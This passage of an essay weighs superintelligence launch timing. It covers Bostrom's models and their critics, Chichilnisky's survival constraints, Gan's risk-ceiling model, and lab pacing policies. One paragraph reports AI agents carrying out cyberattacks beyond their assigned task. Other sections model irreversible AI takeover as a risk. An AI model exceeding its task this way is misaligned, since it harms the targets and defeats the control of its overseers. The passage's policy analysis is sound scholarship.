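Bostrom points out that giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He considers an objection he calls the "full cup," that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On that view, the young have the stronger claim and the launch should come later.

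He rejects the full cup because much of what makes old age unattractive is illness and loneliness, which AI might cure or ease. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own.

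The duty of impartiality also applies among the income beneficiaries, the people alive today, so a steward can't treat the best launch date for the average person as the best date for all of them. Whatever date the steward chooses, some will die waiting for the launch and others will face its dangers sooner than they needed to.

### What the averages leave out

One commenter on Bostrom's paper pointed out that the simplest model compares only averages. In that model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. But it would at least leave survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares about humanity's future should think the first option even worse.

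Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable, and that it ignores fairness. He added that killing people by lottery may differ from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. The reply is fair, but a steward who decides to launch does more than allow progress. Jones concedes a similar point about his own model, which treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of a tenth of the population. He says many people see these as different and might want lower limits on risk.

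Other commenters doubted that everyone would receive the longer lives. Suppose only one person in ten got 1,400 years and the rest still got 40. The average would be 176 years, and a risk of up to 77 percent would be acceptable under the model. But nine people in ten would gain no extra years, so any risk would shorten their expected lives.

They also objected that life extension might not require superintelligence. If other medicine slowed aging, people could wait much longer for superintelligence. Bostrom agrees, and gives an example in which age-related decline is about to drop by 90 percent. A 50-year delay would then lead to no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years does now. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. In the discussion he answered that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, and that if AI short of superintelligence could speed it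 up, that would be another reason to start any pause as late as possible.

Several commenters feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI. The models leave out such outcomes and treat only extinction as failure, so a long life under permanent disempowerment counts as success. Even if such a life were half as good as life today, the simple rule would allow an extinction risk of up to 94 percent in exchange for 1,400 years of it.

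### Caring about what comes after

Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his own views about AI, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper measures people's welfare and mostly ignores what they want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

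Bostrom expects people's wishes for their families to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. This doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died. In the discussion, Bostrom said this wish belongs to the analysis from the impersonal view, which the paper leaves for later work.

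Commenters disagreed about how strong that wish is. Some cited climate policy and the storage of nuclear waste for hundreds of years as evidence that it is strong. Others replied that birth rates are falling and governments run up debts for later generations to pay. Neither kind of evidence settles much, since people can care about humanity's survival without wanting more children or lower debts.

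Even a modest concern for the future would change the results. One commenter adjusted the timing model by assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. Suppose the risk starts at 10 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under Bostrom's assumptions, people who think only of themselves should launch at once. With the commenter's adjustment, they would wait about six and a half years, and the risk would fall to 5 percent.

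Häggström calls Bostrom's focus on people alive today a kind of deniability clause and dreads what policymakers might do with the paper. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth working out as one part of a more complex view. His earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and Bostrom also states in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But a hurried reader could easily remember the surgery analogy and forget that the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born.

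### How an impartial steward should use these models

A steward can best use the models to work out what the income beneficiaries could reasonably ask for. They would have equally good reason to object to a permanent ban, if superintelligence could greatly extend their lives, and to a launch while safety work was still reducing the risk quickly.

Self-interest may also tempt the people who control AI to launch it too soon. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because a selfish developer might respond to a safer system by launching it earlier.

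At the actual death rate, and with safety work that removes 10 percent of the risk each year, people alive today and future generations would both gain from waiting until the risk falls to about 6 percent. After that, the average person alive today would do better if AI were launched, while future generations would still gain from a delay.

If the steward waits another seven years, until the risk is about 3 percent, people alive today lose on average about 1.5 percent of their expected years of life. This loss is again uneven, because about 430 million people would die during those seven years, while the lower risk would save an expected 250 million. But the delay would also raise the chance that future generations exist by about three percentage points. On these figures, the extra seven years are worthwhile for any steward who thinks losing all future generations would be at least as bad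 as the deaths of everyone now alive.

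## Balancing within a limit on the risk of catastrophe

A steward who picks a launch date by weighing lives must decide how much the loss of all future generations counts, and people who agree about the facts can disagree widely about that. A survival constraint seems to avoid this disagreement because the steward balances interests only among options that are safe enough. An economist's work on natural resources formulates this approach mathematically, and some people now propose it as a rule for AI companies.

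### Neither the present nor the future may dictate

In 1993 the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed two axioms for weighing the interests of successive generations. Chichilnisky (2009), in *Avoiding Extinction*, states them for an endless line of generations, each with a level of wellbeing between 0 and 1:

- *No dictatorship of the present:* the ranking of policies must not depend only on what happens to some finite number of early generations.
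- *No dictatorship of the future:* the ranking must not depend only on the distant future, whatever happens to the generations before it.

The ranking must also cover every pair of policies, and a policy must rank higher if it makes one generation better off and none worse off.

Ordinary discounting creates a "dictatorship of the present", in which outcomes for early generations can settle how policies rank. If each generation counts half as much as the one before, starting at 1/2, all generations after the seventh have a combined weight of 1/128, or about 0.008. A policy that is ahead by 0.01 over the first seven generations therefore stays ahead whatever happens later, even if it leads to extinction in the eighth. A lower discount rate moves this cutoff further into the future but doesn't remove it.

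Judging policies by their long-run average creates a "dictatorship of the future", in which only the distant future affects the ranking. A policy that made the first thousand generations miserable would rank above one that made them happy, as long as it left everyone after them very slightly better off.

Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, explains that adding the two methods together satisfies both axioms, though neither method does so alone. If *u₁*, *u₂* and so on are the generations' levels of wellbeing, a policy's value is

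*λ₁u₁* + *λ₂u₂* + *λ₃u₃* + … + *θL*

The *λ*s are positive weights with a finite sum. *L* is the level at which wellbeing settles in the long run, and *θ* is the extra weight on that level. Under some technical conditions, every ranking that satisfies the axioms has essentially this form.

Suppose one policy gives ten generations a wellbeing of 0.9 and then leads to extinction, while another gives every generation 0.8. With the same halving weights, the discounted sums are about 0.899 and 0.8, so discounting alone favors the policy that leads to extinction. The safer policy ranks higher once *θ* is above about 0.124. This is a form of balancing, because a gain for the present can still make up for a small enough loss in the long run. Chichilnisky's requirement that each policy be given a single number rules out strict priority for the long run.

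### When a limit and a weight give the same answer

Chichilnisky's 2009 theorem connects this extra weight with a survival constraint. It compares two problems:

- maximize the discounted sum, on condition that long-run wellbeing is at least some level *K*;
- maximize the discounted sum plus *θL*, with no condition.

According to the theorem, both problems have the same solution if *θ* equals the condition's *shadow price*, which is how much the discounted sum would rise if the steward relaxed the condition slightly. For a natural resource, Chichilnisky equates this price with the value of a little more of the resource on a path that "narrowly misses extinction."

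Suppose, for example, that a steward divides 100 units of a resource between present use and a long-run reserve, and that using *c* units now is worth √*c*. If the steward must keep 36 units in reserve, the 64 units left to use are worth 8, and one more would add about 1/16. A second steward has no required reserve but values each reserved unit at 1/16. This steward also uses 64 units, because any further unit is worth more in the reserve.

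The two stewards agree only because the weight of 1/16 was right for 100 units, so they would disagree if there were more or less of the resource.

| Resource available | Steward with a required reserve of 36 | Steward with a weight of 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units | Uses 14, keeps 36 | Uses 50, keeps none |
| 100 units | Uses 64, keeps 36 | Uses 64, keeps 36 |
| 200 units | Uses 164, keeps 36 | Uses 64, keeps 136 |

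The limit protects the long run only when resources are scarce, while the weight gives it something extra only when they are plentiful. Chichilnisky concludes that anyone who takes a long-run limit into account must accept her axioms. That seems too strong, because people can respect a limit and otherwise ignore the distant future.

The theorem also assumes that wellbeing has an upper limit and can be compared between generations, and the basic model leaves out population growth. To guarantee that a best policy exists, Chichilnisky limits how fast consumption can change. Without a limit of this kind, postponing the switch to sustainable use by another generation would always look better.

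One step in Chichilnisky's proof is doubtful. She treats the infinite sequence of generations as equivalent to a finite list whose last entry stands for infinity. The result is standard for a finite list, but the construction she uses, the Stone–Čech compactification, adds infinitely many points at infinity, not just one. The theorem is best supported as a result about finitely many generations with a condition on the last.

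### When no policy makes survival certain

Chichilnisky's most important assumption for a steward of AI is that the world never ends. She adopts it so that nobody has to plan for "an unknown terminal date," but extinction would be such a date. Her theorem contains no probabilities, and she refers readers to her other papers on catastrophic risks.

If the condition required certainty of long-run wellbeing, every option would fail it, because every option carries some chance of extinction. The steward could use the expected long-run level instead. But if the risk stayed at 1 percent a century forever, humanity would almost surely die out eventually. The expected long-run level would then be zero under every policy, so *θL* would not affect the choice and the present would again dictate it. If the risk shrank fast enough to total only 2 percent, humanity would have a 98 percent chance of lasting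 indefinitely, and a policy that raised this to 99 percent would rank higher on the long-run term. Like Bostrom's argument, this one would therefore depend on whether the time of perils ends.

The steward could also set a risk ceiling by requiring a minimum probability of survival. The theorem doesn't help choose the ceiling, but a shadow price measures how many lives are lost for each percentage point of risk removed. In the opening illustration, the 1 percent ceiling means losing 40 million lives to remove nine percentage points of risk, or about 4.4 million lives per point. If deploying now saved 800 million people, the same ceiling would mean losing about 82 million lives per point. A steward with a ceiling accepts either loss, and ought to know which one applies.

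### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

A ceiling on risk doesn't limit how long people wait for the benefits, so a steward may want to promise a deadline too. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a regulator of AI companies can keep both promises. The ceiling limits the hazard rate in every month, and the deadline limits how many months late AI may reach any level of capability. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes the deadline because a rival country might otherwise take the lead, but it also limits how long patients wait for cures.

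In the model, a lab divides its computing power, or *compute*, among serving customers, making AI more capable, and researching safety. The model covers the period from when AI can do all software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control.

Danger comes from two sources. *State hazard* is the danger, per month, of operating a system of a given capability. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet. A lab that takes twice as long to reach the next level faces the same step hazard but twice as many months of state hazard. A pause stops step hazard, while state hazard continues. In symbols,

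hazard per month = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state hazard, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. If the hazard adds up to *H* over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75 percent chance means *H* is about 1.39.

At full speed, the hazard rises from about 0.005 a month to 1.2 a month, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Gan's ceiling is 0.049 a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month for each. At full speed, the hazard exceeds this ceiling after about 13 months. The deadline allows a delay of 12 months.

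Under Gan's main policy, *learn-then-replay*, the lab first spends up to a year putting all its compute into safety research, without making AI more capable. It then follows its original development path, delayed by the length of that period. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after a year the lab has four times as much. It can then repeat the original capability research with one eighth of its compute instead of half, which leaves seven eighths for more safety research.

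Whether this is enough depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard alone would be about 57 times the ceiling, so getting it under the ceiling takes nearly six halvings. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all compute in safety research, or about 17 months in total. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. Both promises could therefore still be possible if research were somewhat less productive, but not if its productivity were below 57 percent of the assumed level.

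At that minimum, no compute is left for making AI more capable, and the calculation leaves out step hazard. The learn-then-replay policy works only if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work between 57 and 69 percent.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
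| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% at the assumed productivity | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 69% of the assumed level | 8% at that lowest level, 2% at the assumed level | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to the usual share for safety | 108% | 9% at the assumed level, where it breaks the ceiling | 4.7% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% of compute into safety | 100% | 8% at the assumed level | 4.1% |

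The most protective policy thus cuts the risk from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. But they get nothing for the first 30 months, so someone who will die in the second year loses all the benefit they would have had. The loss over five years looks small because compute grows so fast that the first two years supply only about 7 percent of the full-speed total.

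Gan's measure of lost services leaves out the chance that a catastrophe ends them. Suppose services stop when a catastrophe happens. Compared with the value of services at full speed with no catastrophe, customers can expect a little over a quarter at full speed and about 80 percent under the most protective policy (92 percent of 87 percent). On these figures, even people who care only about five years of services should want the delay.

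Whether it is best to learn first depends on when safety research is most productive and how long its results stay useful. With Gan's main assumptions, a one-year pause at the start, with the research compute moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later pause does better. But if safety research on the most capable systems is three times as productive, and half of early safety knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best pause starts after about nine months and leaves a risk of 27 percent instead of 30. Delaying the pause in this way is a milder version of Bostrom's advice to hurry to a capable system and then pause. A ceiling restricts the choice further, because a late pause can't undo an earlier month in which the hazard was too high.

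### Judgments in place of measurements

Gan's figures come mostly from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes hypothetical risk assessors who expect the final stage of development to take 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The assessors think good regulation could cut that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about them.

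Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces such a risk, so Gan worked backward from the 40 percent. He treated the drop from 75 to 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual rate and compute held constant. This requires each month of research to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard, which is the assumed productivity of 100 percent in the table. The 69 percent that learn-then-replay needs is therefore a fraction of a rate Gan derived from an example, and he describes the magnitudes as "judgments, not estimates."

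Some results depend less on these judgments than others. If the full-speed risk were 25, 10 or 5 percent, Gan would lower the ceiling in proportion, and the 57 and 69 percent figures would stay the same. If development took 36 months at full speed, those figures would fall to 50 and 59 percent. But customers would then lose 43 percent of five-year services under the most protective policy, because they would get nothing for four years.

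The model also assumes that the lab obeys the rules, that regulators can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends when AI surpasses the top experts. Anyone who fears superintelligence more than the systems that come before it will find the last assumption hard to accept.

### What the two promises leave undecided

Even if the model is right, an 8 percent risk may be far too high. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive, that risk would amount to 640 million expected deaths. A steward with the 1 percent ceiling from the opening illustration would reject learn-then-replay, although following it would keep both of Gan's promises.

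The monthly ceiling allows a total risk much higher than 8 percent. Gan calculates that a hazard exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Learn-then-replay does better because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period. Any rule that limits risks one at a time has this problem, so a steward who cares about total risk should limit the total. Gan suggests a risk budget for the whole period, though it would also conflict with the deadline if safety research were slow.

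If safety research is unproductive, the steward has to break either the promise to stay under the risk ceiling or the promise to meet the deadline. A lab that slowed down just enough to stay under the ceiling would be 25 months late at half the assumed productivity, and 52 months late at a quarter of it. Even after setting both limits in advance, the steward would still have to choose between balancing the extra delay against the extra risk and giving one promise strict priority.

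A regulator might find it easier to control how labs use compute, because auditors can check this more easily than they can estimate the risk of a takeover. The AI Futures Project also proposes that companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. But such rules fix how fast AI develops, so the risk still depends on how productive safety research is. A ceiling on risk instead delays development for as long as it takes to stay within the ceiling.

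### Three rules in practice

In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, on certain conditions. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can also halt a release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it.

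This rule gives the mission lexical priority over profit on safety issues, since no amount of profit can outweigh it. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and curing diseases would also serve that mission, so the rule doesn't tell directors how to choose between a cure and a safer launch. It is more like a trustee's duty of loyalty, which forbids profiting at the beneficiaries' expense, than the duty to be impartial between beneficiaries.

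The rule did not prevent a serious failure in 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. OpenAI has since said in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, not its directors alone or "any one lab, company, or special interest group."

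Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 as a survival constraint. It required the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. The policy defined its thresholds by what a model could do, not by the probability of catastrophe. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed one of these thresholds.

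In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes the constraint closer to a consideration to be weighed against others, because what the company would lose by pausing now affects whether it must pause. A reasonable argument for the change is that one company's pause may reduce the total risk very little if its rivals carry on. But if every company reasons this way, none of them will pause in a close race, which is when a pause would matter most.

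The AI Futures Project's proposal is the only one of the three to state a risk ceiling. Its example rule is that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month." Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk in advance, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates.

The group admits that this limit is "enormously high." It points out that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. One percent a month is nearly 14,000 times that rate, and the outcome would be far worse. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month, the cumulative risk would reach 40 percent after 17 months and about 60 percent after 30.

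The AI Futures Project suggests setting the limit at whatever level the United States could achieve alone without losing its lead. Regulators could tighten it if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. This limit would constrain each company, but the government setting it would be balancing the risk of a takeover against the risk of falling behind.

| Rule | What it limits | Kind of rule |
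|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's conditions of October 2025 | What directors may consider on safety issues | Lexical priority over profit, but not over benefits to people |
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Training without adequate safeguards | Constraint |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | The same, but no pause without a significant lead | Weight |
| The AI Futures Project's cap | Each company's monthly existential risk | Constraint for companies, set by balancing |

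The cap remains a proposal. Its own designers warn that companies would press assessors for low estimates, that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish companies it disliked, and that monthly limits give little reason to do safety research that pays off only in the long run.

### A year or two

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun helping to build their successors and that the OpenAI incident would have been far worse with more capable agents. He wrote that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" and researchers used it to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, they could greatly reduce the risk.

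Gan's formula shows how much this depends on the productivity of safety research. Like the calculation that gave the 8.3 percent figure, the table assumes a full-speed risk of 75 percent and a wait at the start during which compute does not grow.

| Share of later hazard that a month of research removes | Risk after waiting 1 year | Risk after waiting 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 40% | 18% |
| 4.2% | 57% | 41% |
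| None | 76% | 76% |

A delay of a year or two is valuable if safety research works reasonably well, and slightly harmful if it achieves nothing, because today's systems carry some danger during the wait. Other kinds of slowdown could do more harm. In Gan's scenario, letting companies use only old models for AI research would add 17 percentage points to the risk if safety research achieved nothing, because companies would spend longer operating the most dangerous systems.

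Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that AI needs pacing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead two rival developers, also expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins." The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

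The most common objection to slowing down is competition. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the world may get equally dangerous systems from developers who take less care, or an authoritarian government may gain control of them. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States is four to eight months ahead, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. American companies also protect their models poorly, so if they race ahead, China could obtain the most powerful systems soon after they are built. This is a good argument for slowing down for several months while improving security, but a weak one for slowing down for many years.

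Slowing down also delays cures. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. At the rate in the earlier illustration, a year or two of delay would mean 8 to 16 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 3 percent could easily believe that a year of research would achieve this, but someone who puts it at one in 10,000 could not, because the total risk would be smaller than the required cut.

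Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that some policies reduce risk without slowing innovation much. They want governments to avoid overregulation for now and build up the ability to regulate competently if it becomes necessary. That is sensible whatever the risk turns out to be, and better-informed regulators would also be better at enforcing a limit on it. But it doesn't settle what a government should do if it has adopted every such policy and the risk is still above the limit. A government that waits for clear evidence might also act too late, since in Gan's scenario most of the danger comes in the last three months.

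People on the other side think Amodei asks for far too little. In November he opposed stopping or pausing AI as "infeasible and undesirable." Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that AI is not a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

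Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost absurdly small. He supposes that the decisive phase, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might take six more generations of models. The waiting periods would then total 84 days, compared with the year in Gan's main policy. Anthropic calls the experiment a first small step. A short wait may be useful for learning how to enforce a longer one, but it would add very little safety by itself.

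The AI Futures Project has moved further from Amodei since August, when its members disagreed about whether to slow down aggressively at once. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the group that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. Even he would then base how much risk from AI to accept on the risk from a rival.
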